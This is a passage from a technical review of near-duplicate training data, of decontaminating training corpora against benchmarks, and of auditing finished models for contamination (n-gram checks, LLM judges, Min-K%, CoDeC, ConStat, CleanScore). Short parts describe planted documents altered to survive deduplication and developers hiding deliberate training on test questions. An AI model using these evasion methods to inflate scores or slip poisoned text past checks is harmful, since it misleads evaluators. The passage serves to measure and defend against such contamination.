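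Large corpora also contain more near-matches than small samples would suggest. Kazdan and colleagues embedded all 192 million documents of FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, an already deduplicated corpus of educational web pages. They drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Some increase in similarity is unavoidable as samples grow, because the embedding space becomes more crowded. The increase followed a simple mathematical trend up to about a million documents, but above 10 million, similarity rose much faster than this trend.

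In a corpus of 44 million documents written entirely by language models, this departure from the trend began at about a tenth of the size. Generated text evidently varies less in meaning than the same number of human-written pages. However, these measurements rely on a single embedding model, which the team acknowledges does not represent meaning perfectly.

To combine the two effects, Kazdan and colleagues derived a formula for effective sample size, the number of fully independent documents that would provide as much training signal:

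*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*)

Here, *n* is the number of training documents and *K* is the number of distinct meanings among them. The value ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far two documents with the same meaning push the model in the same direction. If all meanings are equally common, two documents share a meaning with probability 1/*K*. Each document therefore shares its meaning with about (*n* − 1)/*K* others and overlaps with each of them to the degree ρ.

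Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents but only 1 million distinct meanings. For a weak model with ρ = 0.1, the denominator is about 2, so the corpus is equivalent to about 5 million independent documents. For a stronger model with ρ = 0.5, the denominator is about 6, so the same corpus is equivalent to only about 1.7 million. Doubling the corpus to 20 million documents without adding new meanings would raise the effective size to 6.7 million for the weak model but only 1.8 million for the stronger one. If the number of meanings stays fixed, the effective size can never exceed *K*/ρ, which is 10 million for the weak model and 2 million for the stronger one.

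The formula rests on simplifying assumptions, and the training experiments test only part of it. They used exact repeats as a stand-in for paraphrases, and the models had only 34 to 344 million parameters and trained on pools of 100,000 to 100 million unique documents. Because small pools mainly harmed the larger models, a developer who tests a corpus on small models could miss the problem until the main training run. By estimating the number of unique documents from embeddings, the team could predict the models' losses to within about 0.9% on average. That accuracy is good for exact repeats, but the experiments do not show how much paraphrases would harm a large model.

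*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, a related study by many of the same researchers, measures the harm from exact repeats. The researchers kept repeated documents at 10% of the training data and varied only the number of distinct documents in that share. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. For the largest model, again with 344 million parameters, the worst case was on the order of 100 repeats per document, and the model performed as if it had been trained with a third less computation. For a model a tenth of the size, the worst case was about 1,400 repeats. If this trend continues, moderately sized groups of duplicates will matter more as models grow, and removing only very large groups will leave more of the harm in place.

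### Rephrasing on purpose

Developers also add paraphrases to training data deliberately. After removing seven in eight of their prompts as duplicates, Ma and colleagues used another model to rewrite each remaining prompt in more detail, and they kept both versions. Slightly more than half of the 6.1 million generated images in the finished set come from rewritten prompts. Running the same 0.8 check again after the rewriting would probably have deleted many of the new versions. Embeddings can't be used to tell deliberate variants from accidental ones, so developers who both paraphrase and deduplicate need to deduplicate first or keep a record of which texts they generated.

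Much of the evidence that rewriting helps comes from work on image captions, and Liu and colleagues review several such projects. LaCLIP had a language model reword captions, then chose at random between the original and a new version at each training step. VeCLIP and Recap-DataComp-1B used vision-language models to write new captions from the images. All of these projects produced better models. Captions written from the images can add details that the originals left out, whereas rewording mainly teaches the model that different sentences can describe the same picture. Models fine-tuned on Ma and colleagues' set also produced better images, but that result is for the whole set and doesn't show how much the rewritten prompts contributed.

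For text, Niklaus and colleagues reported gains from rephrased web pages, and the scale at which developers now produce such text suggests that others see gains too. The effective-sample-size formula can help explain the limits of these gains. If the 10 million documents in the example above were 1 million web pages in ten versions each, the ten versions of a page would count as about five independent documents for the weaker model but fewer than two for the stronger one. By this reasoning, rephrasing helps most when a model is weak or new text is scarce, and each added version helps less than the one before.

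The formula does not cover every effect of rephrasing. A rewritten page may be clearer than the original, omit advertisements or present the material as questions and answers, and a model could benefit from any of these changes even if the facts are the same. Still, Kazdan and colleagues' measurements of the synthetic corpus are a reason for caution, because a developer who rephrases a narrow set of sources many times may add trillions of tokens but few new ideas.

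### Documents planted to influence a model

Deduplication could in principle limit how often a hostile document appears in training, since exact copies are easy to find and delete. But Shilov and colleagues showed with copyright traps that slight alterations help planted text survive deduplication, and that result does not depend on the text being harmless.

Embedding-based methods might catch more of these copies, but the studies above provide little evidence either way. Abbas and colleagues and the *CuraWeb* team measured how well models performed after training on ordinary web data that nobody had altered to evade their checks. Liu and colleagues tested edited images, but no adversary adapted the edits to their method. In their tests, a classifier that used only image features had an F1 score (a combined measure of false and missed matches) of 0.9997 out of 1 on the original images and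 0 on the most heavily edited versions.

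## Checking training data against a benchmark

A developer can search for copies of each benchmark question much more thoroughly than for copies of each web page, because a benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions while a corpus has billions of documents. However, most published decontamination checks detect only shared wording.

### What developers report

Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the decontamination methods that developers disclosed for nine models, from GPT-3 in 2020 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Seven of the disclosures include an n-gram check. Four of these use 13-grams, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, and two others use sequences of 10 or 20. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check, without giving details.

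The 50-character rule has much the same weakness as the 13-gram rule. The question about the farmer's sheep is 65 characters long, and every 50-character stretch of it contains the word "sheep", so this rule would also miss the version about goats.

Some checks measure how much of a test item appears in the corpus. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted how many occur in three large corpora. They called an item clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur there and dirty if at least 80% do. Of 24 benchmarks, 12 had noticeable contamination, which reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading test. But for reading tests they searched for the passage, not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. A match therefore shows that the passage is online, but not necessarily that the question has leaked.

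Anthropic described a fuller procedure in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how it trained and tested the model. For multiple-choice tests, it removed documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs. For longer test items, it removed documents with more than 40% overlap in 20-token sequences. It also removed documents with canary strings, which some benchmark authors insert to mark their material. Both matching rules let some leaked material through. A document with four exact pairs passes the first rule. A transcription in which every twentieth token differs, perhaps because it writes formulas in another notation, passes the second because it shares no 20-token sequence with the original.

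Anthropic found that some test questions had remained in the training data. In one example, the model made a small mistake while working through a probability question from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its working ended with 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic considered this a sign of memorisation. An investigation found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data.

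Later system cards vary in what they disclose. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, still has a section on decontamination. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April. *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of that model's card, mentions perceptual hashes for finding test images and an acknowledgement that some leakage is inevitable. Another page of the summary, *Section 6*, says that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination.

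Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on decontamination. Its account of the training data lists only deduplication and classification as cleaning methods. Anthropic may well still search its training data for test questions, but the card doesn't explain how. The card also reports results on newer tests such as DeepSWE, whose 113 programming tasks were written from scratch to avoid contamination.

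### Reworded questions in 2023

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that checks based on wording can miss reworded benchmark questions. The researchers had a language model reword the questions of three popular benchmarks, then trained small models on the reworded versions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4 at the time. An n-gram check found no overlap between the reworded questions and the originals.

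The other two benchmarks gave similar results. A 13-billion-parameter model went from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a programming model of the same size went from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a coding test. The larger Llama model also reached 80.9% on MMLU after training on a fully reworded Chinese version.

These models made many passes over a reworded copy of the whole test, so the figures are weak evidence of what accidental leakage would do. They do show that passing an n-gram check guarantees little.

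N-gram checks can also match unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues give the example of two algebra questions about different theorems that have the same answer options, "True, True", "False, False" and so on.

Embeddings can detect many paraphrases, but no single similarity threshold worked for all of MMLU. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed many reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

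### Retrieval followed by a judge

Yang and colleagues avoided the threshold by dividing the check into two stages. For each test question, their LLM decontaminator first uses embeddings to retrieve the *k* most similar training items. A strong language model, GPT-4, then judges whether each retrieved item is a reworded version of the question. A benchmark of *N* questions requires *N* × *k* decisions, however large the corpus is. With *k* = 1, HumanEval's 164 questions require only 164 decisions.

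The team tested the judge on sets of 200 pairs. Half paired a question with a reworded or translated version, and half were random pairs. Across three MMLU subjects and three programming languages, the judge's F1 scores were between 0.94 and 1. A 10-gram check scored 0 on all the reworded and translated questions. Embedding models sometimes scored slightly higher than the judge but were much less consistent. One scored 0.985 on reworded sociology questions and 0.020 on translated ones.

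Random pairs are much easier to reject than the near-misses found by searching a real corpus, and far fewer than half of real pairs are duplicates. The scores therefore show that the judge recognises paraphrases, but not how often it would be wrong in practice.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to public training sets and found reworded versions of 31 HumanEval questions (18.9% of the benchmark) in a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of source code. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21. This could happen without anyone copying the test, because a model that invents thousands of programming exercises will probably produce some that already exist.

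A benchmark's training portion can contain paraphrases of its own test questions. In MATH, a set of competition problems, the test question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" appears in the training portion as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The team found 79 such cases, 1.6% of the test portion.

In GSM-8K, some training and test problems about people's ages differ only in names and numbers. A model can copy the method from the training problem, but not the answer. Yang and colleagues left open whether this counts as contamination, which depends on what the test is meant to measure.

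### Searching an open corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues use a definition of a semantic duplicate that covers many such cases. Their judge accepts a pair if the training item states the same task as the benchmark item, states a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key insight.

Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3 for duplicates of items from four benchmarks. MBPP contains short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces contains problems from programming competitions. ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles, and the MuSR items they used are murder mysteries that can be solved by reasoning from the clues. The search covered a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data, which developers use to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

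An 8-billion-parameter model computed the embeddings. For each MBPP and CodeForces item, the team took either up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash judged these matches, and Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then checked the ones Flash had accepted.

In the current version of the paper, whose figures differ from those in the first version, every MBPP item and 75.9% of the CodeForces items have at least one semantic duplicate. The team found none for MuSR and only a few for ZebraLogic, apart from the verbatim copies. They consider these prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge misses some real duplicates.

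False acceptances could inflate the figures, because an item counts as contaminated if the judge accepts any one of up to 500 candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted one in 500 unrelated pairs, its chance of making no mistake on 500 unrelated candidates would be 0.998^500, or 37%, so it would flag 63% of test items that have no duplicate. The validation used only 23 CodeForces pairs from each category, too few to rule out an error rate this low. The second model probably removed many of these errors, but the 75.9% figure still depends heavily on both models' accuracy.

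Other results suggest that most of the finding is real. The single closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of CodeForces problems and about 90% of MBPP problems, and checking only that match gives the judge far fewer chances to make a mistake. Easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have duplicates, which purely random errors would not produce.

The team then applied published decontamination methods to the pairs they had confirmed. The table shows what share of the pairs each method removed.

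| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo developers had already decontaminated their data, so the pairs may exclude many of the obvious copies that a wording check finds. The figures therefore show how little a second wording check would add, not the share of all leaked questions that each method would catch.

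The kinds of duplicates the team found help explain the low rates. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two items pose different problems that the same algorithm solves, so a comparison of wording could not be expected to match them. Only about 27% of pairs for CodeForces and 30% for MBPP restate the same problem, including translations into another human or programming language.

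### What duplicates do to scores

To test whether semantic duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. In the table, "seen" refers to the half with duplicates in the training data. The last column shows the effect of training on texts that have similar embeddings but are not duplicates. Where the team tried several kinds of duplicates or texts, the table gives the range of results.

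| Benchmark | Before training | Exact duplicates, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% | 65.3–68.6% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% | 22.9% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the questions they duplicated, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves. The 7-point gain on the unseen half is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

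Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that these puzzles and their solutions were too different from the test. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the original test.

Training on similar texts never produced a comparable gain, which the team takes as evidence that duplication matters, not just a shared topic. This comparison is weak for MuSR. The highest cosine similarity between a MuSR item and the Olmo data was only about 0.4, and a manual review found nothing like a MuSR problem in the data, so the "similar" texts were not murder mysteries.

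A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The team trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3's accuracy on the other 125 questions was 62.4% with the duplicates and 51.0% without them. The corresponding figures were 68.9% and 59.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and 74.7% and 63.3% for its Qwen3.5-9B. Exact duplicates had a similar effect on the Qwen models but gave Olmo 3 essentially no gain on these questions.

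The Olmo 3 result is the least certain of the three. After five passes, the contaminated model was no better than the clean one on the unseen questions. Part of the later gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% by the end, hardly better than the 50% or so expected from guessing between each mystery's two suspects.

### How much the results prove

MBPP's tasks are so elementary that any large collection of code is bound to contain equivalents, whether or not anyone has seen the benchmark. Functions for two of the tasks, computing the volume of a sphere and sorting a dictionary by value, will each appear many times. Spiesberger and colleagues chose MBPP partly because they expected to find duplicates of it. The CodeForces result is better evidence that the problem extends beyond beginners' exercises, although it too is strongest for the easier problems. Even unavoidable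 duplicates can affect what a score means, because a model that solves a task it has seen hundreds of times hasn't shown that it can solve a new one.

The choice of MBPP matters more for the "realistic" rate of contamination. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches were real duplicates, which gives the rate of 4 in 10,000 for each test item. The team searched a version of MBPP with 257 test tasks. If each task had its own duplicates at that rate, the duplicates would make up about 10% of the training data. Some examples duplicate several tasks, so the true share would be lower, but a rate this high is plausible only for very common tasks in data with a lot of code. The team took equal numbers of matches from all five datasets, three of which are small post-training sets, so the rate probably fits those three better than web text.

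The researchers then applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in the Olmo data. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if MuSR were as common online as beginners' Python exercises. They call the rate conservative because the judge misses some duplicates. They add that many developers now rephrase text on purpose, which should make duplicates more common in closed corpora than in Olmo's. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that difficult or unusual test questions have duplicates at close to this rate.

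The broad definition also raises the count. In 22.6% of the sampled MBPP pairs and 8.0% of the CodeForces pairs, the training item is a more general problem. The researchers say they accept such a pair only if the general solution fully covers the specific one, since some competition problems need a faster method than the general case. In some accepted pairs, the model would still have to adapt the general solution. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A solution to the second works for the first only if the solver thinks to replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1.

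A duplicate can also come with a wrong answer, because the judge compares only the tasks. In one published pair, Bob tries to minimise the number of cakes Alice can eat, but the program in the training data chooses Bob's moves to maximise it. A model that learned from this example might do worse on the test question. The number of duplicates in a corpus is therefore a poor guide to how much they raise a score.

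To show that the gains were narrow, the team also tested each model on a related benchmark, but the results are hard to interpret. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark paired with MuSR, where guessing would score about 24%, so a lack of improvement could mean that the test was too hard. ARC-Challenge, the comparison for ZebraLogic, contains science questions rather than logic puzzles. On HumanEval, the most suitable of the three, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of improvement on these tests is only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer, and recommend better control benchmarks.

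Accuracy on MuSR rose equally on both halves, even though no mystery in the training data duplicated a question in the unseen half. This also complicates the idea of contamination. The model evidently learned how to handle this type of mystery, helped by solutions from a stronger model that scores about 92% on the test. A developer who commissioned new mysteries in the same style would probably see much the same gain, and removing every duplicate of a test question would not prevent it.

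The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on a whole benchmark but not on related ones. They consider the objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training, in which case narrow learning could be good enough. They reply that developers should then say so, because a benchmark score would no longer measure performance on unfamiliar problems. They conclude that benchmark gains partly reflect shallow generalisation, not that progress is illusory. The evidence supports that conclusion for easy programming tasks and for the MuSR experiments, but it does not show how many points of any released model's score come from natural semantic duplicates.

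### Whether the effects last

The training experiments put the duplicates at the end of training, where their effect is likely to be greatest. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training continues. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on data that contained benchmark questions up to 144 times. When the amount of data followed the Chinchilla rule (about 20 tokens per parameter), even minor contamination raised scores. With more than five times that amount, the models could forget even questions they had seen 144 times.

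Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. If the learning rate is η and the decay setting is λ, then after *T* further steps the technique alone reduces an earlier update to a fraction

(1 − ηλ)^*T*

of its original size. With ηλ = 0.00003, for example, about 5% would remain after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting in practice was faster than this, and concluded that many large models have forgotten the data from the beginning of their training.

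Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model had a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens, or more than 800 per parameter, far above the level at which the effects disappeared. A test question that appears once early in pretraining probably has little influence on the model's score on that question. This is less certain for semantic duplicates, because the model may encounter new ones throughout training. Spiesberger and colleagues caution that contamination in large pretraining runs may behave differently than it did in their experiments.

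Forgetting protects much less against contamination in post-training data, because little training comes afterward. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, the last stage, whose data contained about half of the test verbatim. The researchers think the leaked puzzles probably caused this increase. Still, the 4.5-point gain is small compared with the results Yang and colleagues got by training many times on a reworded test.

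### What a two-stage check costs

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight H100 processors. That is about 384 processor-hours, or 0.68 gigabytes per processor-hour. Nearly all of this text came from a 1% sample of the pretraining data, so the full corpus would be around 25 terabytes and take about 38,000 processor-hours to embed, or more than six months on the same eight processors.

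How much computation it takes to embed a training corpus, relative to training on it, depends on the sizes of the embedding model and the model being trained. Running text through a network takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. Embedding a corpus with an 8-billion-parameter model therefore requires nearly 40% as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it, but less than 1% as much as training a 400-billion-parameter model. The developer has to embed the corpus only once, and checking a new benchmark later requires embedding only the new questions.

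Searching for exact strings takes much less computation than comparing embeddings. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine without graphics processors, which probably helps explain why checks based on wording remain standard. A smaller embedding model would reduce the difference but might miss more duplicates.

Searching post-training data takes little compute. The three Olmo 3 post-training sets total 4.4 gigabytes and would take less than seven processor-hours to embed. A developer without the resources to search the whole corpus could start with the post-training data and get much of the benefit, because it also comes last in training.

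Judging takes the most compute when the aim is to remove duplicates rather than just show that they exist. For MBPP, the team judged about 128,000 pairs. The 1% sample contained roughly 350 million pieces of text, so taking 0.1% of them as candidates gives 350,000 for each test item. Judging all of these for 257 items would require 90 million decisions, and the full corpus would require about 9 billion.

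Spiesberger and colleagues propose using a small, openly released model as a cheaper judge and have trained two as a first step. On a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, the CodeForces version caught 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of the 384 other pairs. If only 0.5% of candidate pairs were duplicates, the same error rates would make about two thirds of its flags wrong. These errors would badly distort an estimate of the amount of contamination, but they matter much less when the aim is only to remove duplicates.

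## Testing a finished model whose training data are closed

Spiesberger and colleagues could search for leaked questions because the Olmo developers publish their training data. Most leading developers do not, so an outside auditor who doubts a benchmark score has to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. The developer decides how much access the auditor gets and may have an interest in the result.

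### Access and incentives

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, sort detection methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the training data or the model's internals, grey-box methods need the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and black-box methods need only its answers. A company that sells online access to a model may provide only its answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probabilities, but the weights come without a list of its training data.

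*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes developers who actively remove test questions from their training data, those who take too few precautions, and those who deliberately train on the questions, some of whom also try to hide it. The researchers judged most developers at the time to be honest but negligent. An auditor cannot tell in advance which kind of developer made a model, so it matters whether a contamination test still works when the developer has an incentive to defeat it. Benchmark authors can help by planting a watermark before release, but most existing benchmarks have none.

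### Looking for familiar text

Membership tests try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest uses the model's loss. For a text of *n* tokens,

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* given the tokens before it)

Suppose a model assigns the five tokens of an unseen phrase probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Its loss, the average negative log probability of the tokens, is 0.69. If training on the phrase raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.41. A variant of this test, Min-K%, uses only the least likely tokens because it assumes that unseen text usually contains a few tokens the model finds very unlikely. With K set to 20, it would use only the last token here, whose negative log probability falls from 2.30 to 0.92.

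Both tests treat a low loss as a sign of exposure, but a model also has a low loss on clichés and simple sentences it has never seen. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for this by comparing the model's loss with that of a reference model that has not seen the text. If the reference model's loss on the phrase is 0.69 and the audited model's is 0.41, the difference of 0.28 suggests exposure. A cliché would have a low loss in both models, so the difference would be small. Ideally, the reference model would differ from the audited one only in its exposure to the test data, but an outsider rarely has such a model.

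A single question gives only weak evidence of whether a model was trained on it, so some methods combine the evidence from a whole benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference computes several membership measures for the benchmark and for a set of unseen texts, then tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. This works only if the two sets are alike in everything except whether the model was trained on them. Otherwise, the test may detect a difference in difficulty or style.

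*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDeC, a method that needs no comparison set. CoDeC measures how well a model predicts a benchmark item, first alone and then with another item from the same benchmark as an example. An example usually helps with unfamiliar material because it reveals the format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned these, the example adds little and may disrupt a memorised sequence. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that the model predicts less well with the example, and the researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign of contamination.

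CoDeC distinguished datasets that models had trained on from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for loss and 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, not single questions. The task was also fairly easy, because the unseen datasets, such as recent news and new benchmarks, were newer than the models' training data and often of a different kind.

Telling which part of a dataset a model has trained on is harder. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried this with four sections of The Pile and four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on it. CoDeC flagged every training and held-out portion, so half of its 32 results were right. Dataset inference was right in 28 of 32. However, it wrongly indicated that OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, had trained on the training portions of two benchmarks,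 MMLU and the reading test DROP. The researchers suspect that it detected differences between the training and test portions, such as difficulty or style.

Across 25 models and three methods, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. That figure counts inconclusive CoDeC scores as failures, but even so, it is a poor basis for accusing a developer. Among the models with undisclosed training data, Google's Gemma 3 models had consistently lower CoDeC scores than the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 models. This may reflect a real difference in exposure, but nobody outside the companies can check.

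### Why reworded copies escape

A model that trains on a reworded version of the question about the farmer's sheep learns little about the original wording, but it may still learn how to solve the problem. Loss and Min-K% can miss this kind of learning because they measure familiarity with particular strings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that Min-K% becomes less reliable when the contamination is paraphrased. Another test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this test cannot detect questions that entered the training data as paraphrases or one at a time.

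In early 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on reworded questions from half of each of four benchmarks. Averaged across the benchmarks, its accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points on the original versions of those questions and by about 6 points on the half it had not trained on.

The detection methods of the time almost entirely missed training on reworded questions. At a false-match rate of 1%, the best membership test caught 21% of the leaked questions when the model had trained on the original wording, but no test caught more than 1.6% when it had trained on reworded questions. Guessing would catch 1%. Testing the model on a newly reworded benchmark did not reveal the leak either, because its lead over a clean model was 15 points on both the original and the reworded versions.

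Access to the training data made a large difference to detection. The two-stage LLM decontaminator from Yang and colleagues recognised more than 97% of the ordinary paraphrases, but only 12–50% of more heavily altered copies, depending on the benchmark. Training on copies that passed the check raised accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so the changes that helped them avoid detection also seem to have made them less useful.

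### Measuring the effect on scores

Later that year, three of the same researchers published *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024). *ConStat* defines contamination as a benchmark score higher than the model's performance on a similar test would predict, rather than looking for traces of test questions. Under this definition, rewording the training data hides contamination only if the resulting gains carry over to the similar test.

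A raw comparison of the two scores would be misleading if one test were harder. ConStat therefore runs a set of reference models on both tests and fits a curve that converts a score on the reference test into an expected score on the original. If *S* is the audited model's score on the original test, *R* its score on the reference test and *H* the curve, then

estimated effect = *S* − *H*(*R*)

In ConStat's illustration, the audited model scores 60% on the reference test and 72% on the original test, which is harder. Reference models that score 60% on the reference test would be expected to score 37% on the original, so the estimated effect is 35 points. ConStat measures uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with random resamples of the questions and the reference models.

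The kind of contamination ConStat can find depends on the reference test. Paraphrases of the original questions show whether a model relies on their exact wording. New questions of the same type show gains that survive paraphrasing but are limited to the leaked questions. A different benchmark for the same skill can show gains on a whole style of question.

The team tested ConStat on 61 deliberately contaminated models, 46 trained on the original questions and 15 on reworded ones. ConStat flagged 60 of the 61 when it used new questions written by a language model. The best membership test flagged 71%, even though the researchers had tuned it on clean questions that a real auditor would not have. When ConStat used paraphrases instead, it flagged 41 of the 46 models trained on the original wording.

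These detection rates are for contaminated models, so they do not show how often ConStat would wrongly flag a clean one. Somewhat reassuringly, it found no dependence on exact wording in any of 20 reference models from established developers. However, it flagged some of them when tested with new questions, including Mistral-7B, whose score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K was about 8 points higher than expected.

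A more distant reference test can detect more widespread gains, but it also makes other explanations more likely. Phi-2's score on GSM8K was 39 points higher than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that much of this gap comes from the answer format. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, but they ran MathQA in a way that required the model to choose an option immediately. ConStat also measures contamination only relative to the reference models, so it will underestimate the effect if all of them have trained on the test.

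### A performance gap with an interval

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) introduces an audit that needs only right-or-wrong scores and no reference models. An auditor rewrites each sampled question without changing its numbers, facts or answer, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and rewritten questions. The following example uses invented results and one rewrite per question, although the actual audit uses two.

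Suppose an auditor tests a model on 200 questions from a large benchmark and on a rewrite of each one. The model answers both versions correctly for 130 questions, only the original for 26, only the rewrite for 10, and neither for 34. Its accuracy is 78% on the originals and 70% on the rewrites, a gap of 8 points.

Each question scores 1 if the model solves only the original, −1 if it solves only the rewrite, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is 0.08, or 8 percentage points, and the variance is 36/200 − 0.08², or about 0.174. The standard error of the mean is √(0.174/200), or 2.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 13.8 points. Since the interval excludes zero, the model almost certainly does better on the published wording.

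A model that has never seen the questions could also score lower on the rewrites, because they might be slightly harder or less natural. To account for this, Opoku and Banahene use a control set of private questions that no model can have trained on. The auditor rewrites these in the same way and measures the gap again. Suppose the control set also has 200 questions and gives a gap of 3 points with a standard error of 2.5. Subtracting this from the first gap of 8 points leaves 5 points, with a standard error of √(2.9² + 2.5²), or about 3.9. The interval now runs from −2.6 to 12.6 points, so the result is compatible both with no contamination and with contamination that inflates the score by more than 12 points.

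Even this assumes that rewriting affects public and private questions equally. If the two effects might differ by up to 2 points, the interval widens by 2 points at each end. The auditor could halve the sampling error by using four times as many questions, but no number of questions would remove the uncertainty about the control set.

### What a gap can and cannot show

A model can score lower on paraphrased questions even without contamination. Navarro Carranza, in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded questions from ARC, a science benchmark, and found that two 7-billion-parameter models became noticeably less accurate. The drop could reflect memorisation of the original questions or brittleness, where a model relies on superficial features of the wording that happen to lead to correct answers, and the comparison alone cannot distinguish between them.

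In a 2026 reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng, discussed by Opoku and Banahene, paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, lowered clean models' scores by about 21 points. An auditor without a control set or clean reference models could easily mistake such a gap for strong evidence of cheating.

The absence of a gap between scores on original and paraphrased questions is just as hard to interpret. To find out how much contamination this comparison misses, Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording, relative to questions left out of training, and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two versions would detect only the 6-point difference. The researchers estimate that the comparison misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. Values above 100% would mean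 that the leak raised accuracy more on the paraphrases than on the original wording, in which case the comparison would detect nothing.

The true inflation may be even larger, because neither figure includes any benefit that spread to the questions that were not leaked. Similarly, among the models that ConStat flagged on GSM8K using paraphrases, the estimated effect was on average 2.28 times as large when the comparison used new questions instead.

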